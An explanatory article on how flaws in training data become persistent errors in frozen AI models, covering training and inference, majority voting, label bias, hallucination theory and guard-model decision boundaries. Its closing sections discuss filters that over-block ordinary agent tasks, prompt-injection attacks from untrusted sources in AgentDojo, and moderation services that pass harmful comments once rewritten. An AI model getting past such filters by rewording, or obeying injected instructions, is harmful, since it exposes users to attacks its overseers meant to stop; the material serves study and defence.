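# Error lock-in in frozen AI models: how flaws in training data persist after release

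## Frozen models and the argument that their errors are locked in

Error lock-in means that an error an AI model acquired in training persists for as long as the weights that carry it are in use. Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine its outputs. Most AI models stop learning when their developers release them, and each model then uses the same weights to answer every user until the developer replaces them. If the training data were biased or incomplete, or if someone planted material in them to mislead the model (data poisoning), the released model can contain an error that recurs whenever a user sends the kind of input that triggers it.

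How much this matters depends on how reliably bad data cause lasting errors and what anyone can do about them after release. Answering both questions requires some background on how developers make a model and what happens when people use it.

### Training, release and use

Modern language models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them step by step to improve the network's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, divides the work into stages, two of which matter most here.

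Pretraining comes first and takes the most data and computing power. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, much of it text from across the internet, over weeks or months. The network's task is to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, writes the goal as finding the weights θ that minimise

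L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(next token | the tokens before it)

where the sum runs over every position in every training document. The loss L falls when the model gives a high probability to the token that the document really contains. Whether the document is true does not enter into the formula, so a model that reproduces a widely repeated falsehood scores as well on it as on a widely repeated truth.

Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. The developer trains it further on chosen examples and rewards outputs that human raters prefer or that pass a program's checks, as with mathematics and code. These steps also change the weights. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification, then release the model.

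Specialists call the use of a released model inference. The model takes in a text, computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In Krishnamurthy's toy example, the text so far is "The dog chased" and the candidates for the next word are "cat" (probability 0.659), "ball" (0.242) and "car" (0.099). These computations read the model's weights but don't change them. Telling the model that it did a good job therefore leaves it unchanged, as the AI news outlet Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*.

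When a user corrects a frozen model, the correction becomes part of the input for the next answer, so it can improve that answer while the session lasts. The correction is lost when the session ends. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), a paper mostly by Google researchers, compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but forms no new ones.

### Four levels of adaptation

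Many products now carry something over from one session to the next, which can be mistaken for learning in the full sense. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) classify systems by what changes. They start from a frozen system, in which nothing changes, and add three levels of continual learning, labelled CL1 to CL3.

| Level | What changes after release | How long the change lasts | Weights |
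|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen system | Nothing | – | Fixed |
| In-context (CL1) | The text of the current session | Until the session ends | Fixed |
| Storage-based (CL2) | An external store, such as a chatbot's memory or a searchable set of documents | Across sessions | Fixed |
| Parameter-based (CL3) | The weights, or other parameters of the system | Across sessions | Changing |

A product can combine several levels. CL1 and CL2 are in wide use, while changing the weights in response to experience after release is mostly a research topic. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions from a developer and one-off retraining that a user orders from the scheme, because neither is a continuous and automatic response to experience.

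They write a system's internal state after turn t of session s as zₛ,ₜ. This state can include earlier messages, stored memories and the weights. The system's output for an input x is drawn from the distribution p(· | zₛ,ₜ, x). In a frozen system the state never changes, so zₛ,ₜ = z₀,₀ for every s and t, and the output distribution depends only on x. If two people send the same question a month apart, each possible answer, including any wrong one, has the same probability for both.

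A frozen system in this sense is rarer than a frozen model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* follows the standard distinction between the two, describing GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. A chatbot with memory is not a frozen system, because a note saved last week can change today's answer. The model inside it is still frozen, because the memory is a separate database and the software only copies entries from it into the model's input. Retrieval similarly places documents before the user's question, and Krishnamurthy notes that this leaves the trained weights unmodified.

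Whether an error is locked in depends on the model's weights. A memory entry may help one user's chatbot avoid a mistake, but the mistake stays in the weights, and every user without that entry still encounters it.

### How far freezing is still the norm

Wilf-Townsend reported in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025) that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. The closest example he named was Cursor, a coding-assistant company that updates its Tab model several times a day. A month later, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) described the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not reached the most advanced models and was still some way off.

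Others expected a quick change. Transformer quoted the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, and the essay *Are we in a continual learning overhang* argued that the missing techniques might be closer than most people assume. But on 27 October 2026 Google Research's *The sleep framework*, which introduces a method for continual learning, still described deployed language models as "largely static". Google had an interest in presenting the problem as unsolved, since it was offering a solution, but the developers' own technical documentation also supports that description.

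Anthropic is the most explicit about keeping released models fixed. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not update the weights of an existing model ID and releases any updated version under a new one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page offers developers snapshots that lock in a specific version so that behaviour stays consistent. Google is slightly less definite and tells developers that its stable Gemini models "usually don't change".

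A developer can change how a frozen model behaves by altering the software around it. Anthropic lists the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic as parts that may change and occasionally produce minor differences in what users see. A developer can also put a new model behind an existing product name. OpenAI offers a model name, chat-latest, that always points to the newest model in ChatGPT for paying users. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists an update to it on 24 November 2026, and OpenAI had also updated it on 7 October and 6 August. In May, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant without changing its name. Somebody who uses such a product for a year may go through several sets of weights without noticing, but each set is frozen while it is in use.

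The time a version stays in service varies widely. Krishnamurthy puts the update cycle at weeks to months. Google Cloud's *Model versions* gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a planned life of one year, from 17 June 2025 to 17 June 2026. OpenAI still listed a GPT-4o snapshot dated August 2024 among its available models two years later. A version can also stay in service longer for reasons unrelated to any particular error. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Such a pause may well be wise, but it also delays models that might correct errors in the current ones.

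### What counts as error lock-in

A frozen model's error counts as lock-in only if it comes from training, is in the weights at release, and is systematic, meaning that it recurs on the same kind of input and does not average out over repeated attempts. Three other problems look similar to the user.

Outdated knowledge differs from error lock-in because the model learned something that was true at the time, such as the name of last year's office-holder. Developers publish dates that help users predict such mistakes. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* states that Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on public information through July 2025, but that its knowledge is most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. A user who knows the date can look up anything more recent. Users have no similar guide to where locked-in errors occur. Mistakes about the months between January and July are a borderline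 case. The training data covered those months less well, so a mistake about them comes from a gap in the data and was present at release. It counts as error lock-in if it recurs.

Performance can also fall because the inputs change. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that predict maintenance needs at the engineering company Bosch, where production grew to cover 25 product configurations over five years. A model that fits the early configurations can fail on later ones even if its original data had no flaws. Training it on the new configurations can erase what it learned about the old ones. This kind of failure and locked-in errors both involve fixed weights that do not adapt. But a model like those at Bosch would have passed a test on release day, whereas a locked-in error is already present then, even if testing misses it.

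Other errors are random slips. The draw in Krishnamurthy's example gives "ball" about one time in four even though "cat" is the likelier word. If "cat" is right, repeating the question many times and taking the most common answer will almost always give "cat". So will lowering the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often less likely words come up. But if flawed data had pushed the probabilities the other way, with 0.659 on "ball", the same remedies would make matters worse, because both would select the wrong word nearly every time. A random slip can still affect the rest of an answer, since every later word builds on it, and Krishnamurthy describes how a text can drift into fluent falsehood this way. A new attempt starts without that slip, but a systematic error remains because the model still uses the same skewed probabilities.

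The distinction between systematic and random errors is not perfectly sharp, because a frozen model's weights also fix how often it makes random ones. A model that makes them too often will keep doing so until its developer replaces it. But the weights don't fix which attempts go wrong, so a second try can help.

### How many wrong outputs one error can produce

A rare error in a frozen model can still produce many wrong outputs, because the same weights answer everyone. A simple product gives the scale:

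wrong outputs = error rate × queries per day × days until replacement

If an error affects 1 query in 100,000, a model that receives a billion queries a day will produce 10,000 wrong outputs a day. If the model stays in use for 120 days before a new version replaces it, the total reaches 1.2 million. These are round numbers chosen to show the scale, not measurements of any product.

Under the same assumptions, a version used for a full year produces 3.65 million wrong outputs. A partial repair helps more the earlier it comes. If the developer adds a filter after 30 days that stops nine in ten wrong outputs, the total falls to 390,000, and more than three quarters of those reach users before the filter exists.

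An error this rare is also easy to miss before release. A test with 10,000 queries drawn at random from ordinary use has only about a one in ten chance of triggering it even once. Developers can write queries that target the error, but only if they already suspect it.

An average error rate does not show which users are affected. A systematic error at 1 in 100,000 may mean that the model fails on every query of one uncommon type, such as questions in a language with few speakers or about an unusual medical condition. People who ask such questions then get a wrong answer every time, while everyone else sees a model that works. The formula also counts outputs without measuring harm, which varies because some users will spot the mistake and lose only a minute, while others will act on it.

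### The argument in five premises

The claim that errors in frozen models are locked in can be set out as an argument:

1. Flaws in training data become systematic errors in the model.
2. These errors survive the rest of training, including post-training, and so reach the released weights.
3. The deployed model does not correct them by itself.
4. Repairs from outside, such as filters and added instructions, are partial.
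5. The weights change only when a new version replaces them.

Therefore the error persists until a new version arrives.

Premises 1 and 2 have to hold for only some flaws. Much bad data may leave no trace in the model, or a trace that post-training removes. The argument applies to the flaws whose effects remain, and how worried one should be depends on how many there are.

Premise 5 is close to true by definition, since a version is one released set of weights. It leaves open how often new versions are released and whether the next one will be free of the error. A company that updates its model several times a day satisfies the premise as fully as one that updates it once a year, but its errors may last only hours. Because the next version may contain the same error, the conclusion sets a minimum on how long the error lasts but no maximum.

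Premises 1, 2 and 5 are enough to show that the error stays in the *weights*. Premises 3 and 4 support the claim users care about, that the model keeps producing wrong *outputs*. A filter that caught every wrong output would end the problem in practice without changing the weights. A critic would therefore gain most by challenging premises 3 and 4. Premise 3 is only that the model does not correct itself, not that it never could. It would be false of a model that reliably caught its own mistake in every new session, even if the weights stayed the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the opposite case with an imagined coding assistant that repeats the same mistake after a hundred corrections, but this example is not a measurement. The following sections test each premise against the evidence.

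## How biased and incomplete training data become systematic errors

Because the training loss takes no account of truth, a model can lower it by copying the mistakes in its data. Suppose many training documents contain the same sentence about a historical date, and a share q of them give the same wrong date. If the model assigns probability p to the wrong date and 1 − p to the right one, its average loss on that sentence is

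−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = q, so at the lowest possible loss, the model produces the wrong date as often as its sources do. If 30% of the sources are wrong, the model is wrong 30% of the time. Real models only approximate this minimum. They also use the same weights for every input, so skewed examples affect the answers to similar questions too, and the error recurs across a whole kind of input.

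### Why repeating the question removes some errors and entrenches others

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, remedies random errors by taking the most common of several answers. Two models might each answer a question correctly 40% of the time. The first spreads its wrong answers evenly over twelve alternatives, at 5% each, while the second gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time.

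| Wrong answers | Correct with one answer | Correct with the most common of 15 | Correct with the most common of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered over twelve alternatives | 40% | Over 90% | Nearly 100% |
| Always the same | 40% | 21% | 2% |

Taking the majority vote over a model's repeated answers improves accuracy when its errors are scattered, because the wrong answers split the vote. It reduces accuracy when the model gives the same wrong answer most of the time, which tends to happen when a falsehood is widely repeated in the training data.

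Voting can be very effective when errors are spread across different wrong answers. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), taking the most common of 40 answers raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives a formula in which this benefit shrinks to zero as the errors become perfectly correlated. Voting can even do harm, as in the second row of the table.

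In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models (1 billion to 72 billion weights) on trivia and science questions. When a model got a question wrong, they sampled 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the first. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

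Self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer, are also hard to detect. Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy, a method that treats disagreement among a model's answers to the same question as a warning sign. For one Llama model's answers to science questions, the method scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, where 1 means perfect separation of right from wrong answers and 0.5 means guessing. The researchers suggest that self-consistent errors may come from misconceptions in the training data or biases from later supervised training, but they don't establish the cause.

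Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, make fewer errors, but the errors they still make are more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match, for both models and on all five benchmarks. On one mathematics benchmark, the smaller model's rate of matching wrong answers rose from 38% to 51%. But reasoning also shrank the set of problems that the models mostly got wrong by a factor of 2.7. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting, which takes the most common of several answers, helped about as much overall with reasoning as without it.

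Evidence is mixed on whether polling several different models avoids these errors. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which one Qwen model made self-consistent errors, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found much more overlap among 15 models. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The two overlap figures aren't directly comparable, because a short list of options makes coincidental agreement more likely. Shared gaps in the training data could explain the legal result, but so could wrong options that are plausible for other reasons.

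### What biased and incomplete data do to the learned function

Data are biased if they differ in a consistent direction from the truth or from the cases the model will be used on. The cause may be wrong or skewed labels, unrepresentative sampling or accidental correlations. Data are incomplete if groups, cases or facts are missing or rare. A dataset can have several of these flaws.

| Flaw | What the model learns | Effect of more data from the same source |
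|---|---|---|
| Labels wrong in a consistent direction | The labellers' rule instead of the true one | The model fits the wrong rule more closely |
| Unrepresentative sampling | A rule that suits the over-represented cases | The proportions stay the same |
| Accidental correlation | A shortcut that works only within the data | The shortcut looks more reliable |
| Missing or rare groups, cases or facts | A guess based on whatever is most similar | Slow improvement if they are rare, none if they are absent |

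Mislabelled data do not always cause lasting errors, because more data can compensate for random mistakes. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) derives a rule for yes-or-no labels: if each label is flipped with probability η, D labels are worth about D(1 − 2η)² clean ones. At an error rate of 20%, a million labels are worth about 360,000 clean ones, so a developer can compensate by collecting nearly three times as many.

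Consistent mistakes behave differently. Suppose that labels for some kind of case are off by b on average and scatter around that average with variance σ². A model that predicts the mean of n such labels has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n

Adding more data shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the squared bias, b². The same arithmetic applies to a guard model trained on skewed judgements of what is harmful. An attacker who poisons the training data creates this kind of bias deliberately.

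Unrepresentative sampling is easy to overlook because training and testing both tend to use averages. If a group makes up 2% of the data and a model errs on 30% of cases from that group but only 5% of the rest, its overall error rate is 5.5%. A developer who wants 1,000 examples from the group has to collect 50,000 examples from the same source.

An accidental correlation can mislead a model even if every label is right. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine. A model can then predict serious illness by recognising images from that machine, and it will fail at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone.

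In skin-image models, gaps in the data combine with errors in the labels. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, models trained mostly on light skin do worse on darker skin, and the dermatologists who label the images are also less accurate on darker skin. More images of darker skin would fix the sampling but not the labels.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

One small error, the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", is unusually easy to trace. It sounds like a laboratory technique, but no such technique exists. In the 1950s the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* published two papers set in columns. Digitisation later read across the gap between columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron microscopy" in the other.

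The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" then appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, in 2017 and 2019. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, attribute this to a separate accident. The real technique is scanning electron microscopy, and the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase.

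Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers problems in scientific publishing, reported how the phrase came to light. In November 2022 a Russian chemist who writes under a pseudonym flagged it in a paper from a Springer Nature journal. The software engineer Alexander Magazinov then found more examples and suggested a two-column article from 1959 as the origin. Springer Nature retracted the first paper in 2024, citing compromised peer review among other concerns. The publisher MDPI corrected another paper to read "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier at first defended the phrase as short for electron microscopy of vegetative structures, although the paper it appeared in was about bacterial cellulose. Snoswell and colleagues report that Elsevier eventually issued a correction.

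To test whether AI models had absorbed the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to complete. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce it, but GPT-3 did so consistently. In a GPT-3.5 model, it was 2.2 times as likely as the next most likely completion. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which came from two different companies. The researchers compared what they knew of each model's training data and identified CommonCrawl, a vast collection of scraped web pages, as the most likely source.

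That last step is an inference, because developers keep the exact contents of their training data secret. The snippets also came from the original papers, so the test shows that the weights contain the phrase, but not how often ordinary users encountered it. The case still fits the loss calculation well, because until 2022 hardly anyone had reason to write that the technique does not exist, and the training data presumably contained almost nothing to counter the phrase.

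Snoswell and colleagues use the term "digital fossil" for an error that AI systems have preserved and reinforced and that is nearly impossible to remove from the store of human knowledge. Authors who use AI to write papers may contribute to this reinforcement, because their papers can enter the next model's training data.

### Why models get rare facts wrong

A faulty scan adds a falsehood to the training data, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument that pretraining leads to errors even when the data contain none. The paper uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence.

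Their proof links writing a true statement to the easier task of recognising one. A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible text, so one can use it as a classifier by counting texts above a certain probability as valid and the rest as errors. Imagine testing this classifier on a mixture, half of it true statements and half randomly chosen errors. The model's error rate when it writes text then satisfies

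error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts and |E| is the number of plausible wrong ones. Their ratio is tiny for a question such as someone's birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how miscalibrated the model's probabilities are around the chosen threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because whenever it is not zero, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the loss. If a model cannot tell true birthdays from false ones at all, it misclassifies about half the mixture, and the formula then implies that nearly every birthday it writes will be wrong.

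Models are most likely to get rare facts wrong because many of these facts follow no pattern. A model can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them, so it has to have seen the date in training, preferably more than once. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, but they are less reliable for people whose birthday appears only in an obituary. As a rough minimum, the theory predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate builds on Alan Turing's idea of using the share of items that appear once in a sample to judge how much the sample has missed.

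Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, and it gave three different dates, all wrong. The failure is systematic even though the answers look random, because choosing the most common answer cannot recover a fact the model never learned. Someone who repeats the question can at least see from the disagreement that the answers are unreliable, but when a falsehood dominates the training data, the answers agree and repetition doesn't reveal the error.

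Some recurring errors have little to do with the training data. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, answering two or three. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spells the word out and correctly counts one. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data and conclude that V3 is a poorer model for this task.

Under this theory, a finished product can still avoid hallucination. A system that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. "Why Language Models Hallucinate", a paper with three authors from OpenAI, blames the usual tests for rewarding guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, so developers who optimise for such scores have a reason to keep their models guessing.

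### When the label measures the wrong thing

Accurate and plentiful data can still produce a systematic error if they measure something other than what the developer cares about. The best-documented case is a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the program's scores, medical records and costs for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. For its care programme, the hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile.

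The developer wanted to predict who would need care, but trained the program to predict who would cost the most. It predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. Among the top 5% of scores, average costs the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because of barriers to access and lower trust in the health system. So the program treated Black patients as healthier than they were. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

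Excluding race from the program's inputs did not prevent the bias. Doctors considered the scores alongside other information, but their review helped only a little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that followed the scores without regard to race. Changing the label had a larger effect. When the researchers trained new models on the same data, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% when the label was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

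This kind of flaw, often called label bias, needs a different fix from a shortage of data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) introduces AEquity, a measure that helps tell the two apart by estimating from a small sample how hard each group's data are to learn. In health-cost data like Obermeyer's, high-risk Black and White patients differed clearly on this measure when the label was total cost. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the label was chronic conditions, which pointed to the label as the problem. For chest X-rays, the remedy was more targeted data collection, which reduced the performance gap between groups by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis.

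### When scale and cleaning help

Larger models and cleaner data remove some of these flaws. More data compensate for random labelling errors, and larger models make fewer of the errors that vary from one answer to the next. Larger models and datasets should also cover more rare facts. However, the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues counted did not decline with model size. Their largest model had 72 billion weights, so the trend may not hold for today's strongest models.

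In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue that some errors will remain however large a model is. They prove that, for any list of models, one can construct a set of correct answers that each model fails to match at least once. This result has little practical relevance because the answers are constructed specifically to defeat the models. More relevantly, they argue that a model with finite capacity must compress what it learns, and that arbitrary facts don't compress because they have no pattern. Neither argument gives an error rate for a real model.

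Cleaning training data works best when mistakes stand out from the correct examples around them. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) introduces a method that uses a trained model to find wrong labels in its own training data. In one test, the researchers changed 40% of the labels in certain image categories to a similar category, such as from truck to automobile. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), the method scored 0.99 and 0.94 on two sets of images. It scored only 0.77 on news articles with mistakes made by human annotators, where a competing method reached 0.85. The image test was probably easier because 60% of the labels in each affected category were still right. If most labels in a category were wrong, the correct ones would look like the exceptions.

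A developer can search directly for a known error, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that removing every page that contains "vegetative electron microscopy" would also remove the articles explaining that the phrase is nonsense. CommonCrawl contains millions of gigabytes of data, so nobody can read through it to find similar phrases that have gone unnoticed. In the hospital data, a search for wrong labels would have found nothing, because the cost figures could all be correct and still be a poor measure of who was ill.

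## Why a misplaced decision boundary blocks good outputs and passes bad ones

The hospital program that ranked patients by cost passed over some patients who needed extra care and selected healthier ones. Any model that accepts some inputs and rejects others can make both kinds of mistake. This includes guard models, which screen what goes into or comes out of another model, and assistants that refuse some requests. Training gives each model a decision boundary, the line between what it accepts and what it rejects, and freezing the weights keeps that line in place.

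A filter can be too strict and too lax at the same time, blocking some good outputs while passing some bad ones. This is harder to fix than either fault alone, because adjusting the strictness reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

### False positives, false negatives and the threshold

A false positive is a good output or request that a filter blocks. A false negative, or miss, is a bad one that it passes. The false positive rate is the share of good outputs and requests that the filter blocks, and the miss rate is the share of bad ones that it passes.

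Most filters give each input a score, such as an estimated probability of harm, and block everything that reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter, so it misses fewer bad inputs but blocks more good ones. Raising it does the opposite. Plotting the two error rates at every threshold gives the filter's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen bad input scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. It is 1 for a filter that ranks every bad input above every good one and 0.5 for a filter that scores inputs at random.

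*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses a classical result from statistics to show that the information available about an input sets a best possible trade-off curve between missed attacks and blocked legitimate inputs, which no filter or combination of filters can beat without more information. To measure this trade-off in practice, Ray had 23 models score 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. With a threshold meant to miss at most 10% of attacks, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. With a 5% target, the procedure blocked everything for all 23 models, because the sample had too few attacks to set a finer threshold.

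Ray also ran an agent with a filter in front of its tools. Over 949 test episodes, a strict filter cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 by blocking 78% of the agent's tool calls. The share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. In one group of office tasks, no attack had succeeded even without the filter, yet the completion rate fell from 26% to 16%.

Missing information can make both errors unavoidable. Ray gave judging models each of 123 tool calls twice, once as the user's own request and once as an instruction from an untrusted source. The call itself was identical, so a filter given only the call could do no better than chance. When the models were also given the source, one with 7 billion weights scored the version from the untrusted source higher in 116 of the 123 pairs. A model with 3 billion weights did so in 15 pairs and gave both versions the same score in the rest.

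### A wrong threshold and a wrong direction

A simple geometric model separates the two ways of misplacing a boundary. Each input is a point on a plane, and the points form a standard Gaussian cloud, which is densest at the centre and has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The true boundary is a straight line through the centre, with good inputs on one side and bad inputs on the other. The learned boundary is also a straight line through the centre, but at an angle φ to the true one.

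The two lines cut the plane into four wedges. In two of them the filter is right. The other two each have the angle φ, and one contains good inputs that the filter blocks while the other contains bad inputs that it passes. Because the cloud is round, each wedge holds a share of the points proportional to its angle:

good inputs blocked = bad inputs passed = φ/2π of all inputs

The total share of errors is φ/π. When φ is 36 degrees, a filter that receives 10,000 inputs blocks 1,000 good ones and passes 1,000 bad ones. The result holds in higher dimensions because the errors depend only on the plane in which the two boundaries differ.

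The table shows what happens when the developer moves the threshold, which shifts the learned line sideways without turning it.

| Learned boundary | Good inputs blocked | Bad inputs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, half a standard deviation too strict | 1,915 | 0 |
| 36 degrees off, threshold at the centre | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 36 degrees off, half a standard deviation stricter | about 2,200 | about 290 |
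| 36 degrees off, one standard deviation stricter | about 3,460 | about 50 |
| 36 degrees off, half a standard deviation looser | about 290 | about 2,200 |

A filter with the right direction and the wrong threshold makes only one kind of error, and correcting the threshold removes it. No threshold removes all of the tilted filter's errors. As its threshold gets stricter, the tilted filter also blocks more good inputs for each additional bad one it stops. The first half standard deviation stops about 710 more bad inputs and blocks about 1,200 more good ones, or 1.7 good inputs for each bad one. The next half stops only about 240 more bad inputs and blocks about 1,260 more good ones, or more than five for each bad one.

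The threshold is usually a single number that software applies to the model's score, so a developer can change it without changing the weights. The direction of the boundary is in the weights, so it stays fixed while they are frozen. Training labels that are uniformly too strict mainly shift the threshold, but the boundary tilts if the data link harm to something irrelevant, for instance through an accidental correlation.

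The example is unrealistic in some ways. Half of its inputs are bad, whereas most requests to a real product are harmless. It also uses a straight boundary, but the boundaries of real neural networks curve, so they can be right for some kinds of input and badly tilted for others.

### Friendly slang and polite threats

Suppose a filter for abusive messages learned from comments in which abuse and slang often appeared together. Give each message a value h for hostility and a value s for slang, with zero as the average of each. A message is abusive if h is above zero, however much slang it contains. A filter whose boundary is 36 degrees off computes the score

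0.81h + 0.59s

and blocks a message if the score is above zero. A friendly message full of slang, with h = −0.5 and s = 1, scores about 0.18, so the filter blocks it. A politely worded threat, with h = 0.5 and s = −1, scores about −0.18 and passes. A threshold low enough to catch the threat would block even more friendly slang.

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, found something similar in four commercial moderation services: OpenAI's Moderation API, Perspective, Google Cloud's Natural Language API and Clarifai. They submitted comments from a public toxicity dataset and from political forums on Reddit, along with a version of each comment rewritten by GPT-3.5 Turbo. After the rewriting, the share of comments that OpenAI's service flagged changed by 20 to 32 percentage points, depending on the dataset. For the other three services, the share changed by 5 to 17 points.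 Translating one sentence of each comment into German and back changed the share by at most about 6 points.

For every service except Google's, most of the changes were from unsafe to safe. OpenAI's service passed 65% of the Reddit comments it had originally flagged. Some of these changes may have been correct, because rewriting can remove the harm. The researchers checked 100 harmful Reddit comments by hand and judged that 16 had become harmless, far too few to explain the whole change.

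Individual comments suggest that the services both block acceptable comments and pass harmful ones. All four flagged a complaint about companies "selling crap to Walmart", which is arguably just rude, but passed a rewritten version that mentioned low-quality products. They also flagged a remark that women should learn not to be stupid, but passed a version that kept the insult without the crude word, advising women against foolish decisions and doubting that they could be taught. Achara and Chhabra picked these examples because all four services had changed their verdict, so they show how the failure works but not how common it is.

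The audit also compared how often the services flagged comments that mention different groups. All four services showed their largest gaps for sexual orientation. For OpenAI's service, the flagging rates for comments that mention heterosexual people and comments that mention other orientations differed by 13 percentage points. The gap for gender was 7 points. These figures count all flags, not only mistaken ones, so real differences in how abusive the comments were could explain part of a gap. Achara and Chhabra tested text-moderation-007, and later versions of OpenAI's service may behave differently.

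### When the inputs or the rules change

A decision boundary can work for one kind of violation and not another. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, a Meta guard model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. On Ray's own set of 60 agent actions, it caught 85% of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of acceptable actions. On the AgentDojo tasks, it caught 54% of the attackers' goals and wrongly blocked 10% of ordinary tasks. The miss rate rose from 15% to 46% while the false positive rate hardly changed, so a difference in strictness cannot explain the result.

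Ray's explanation is that Llama Guard learned to recognise harmful content, which overlaps only partly with actions an agent should not take. For example, an instruction to send a file to a stranger may contain no harmful words. The samples are small, with only 35 attackers' goals in AgentDojo. Some of those goals look harmless unless one knows who gave the instruction.

Even a filter with the better of the two results would wrongly block many good requests in ordinary use. If 100 of 10,000 requests are bad, it would stop 85 bad requests and 891 good ones.

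The rules can also change after a guard model's release. A medical education site may allow nudity that a children's service forbids. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyShiftBench, a benchmark that tests whether image filters follow the rules they receive with each image. Its 2,000 test cases use only 265 images, 262 of which are acceptable under some rules and forbidden under others. A filter that applies one fixed standard for unsafe images will therefore block some images that the current rules allow or pass some that they forbid.

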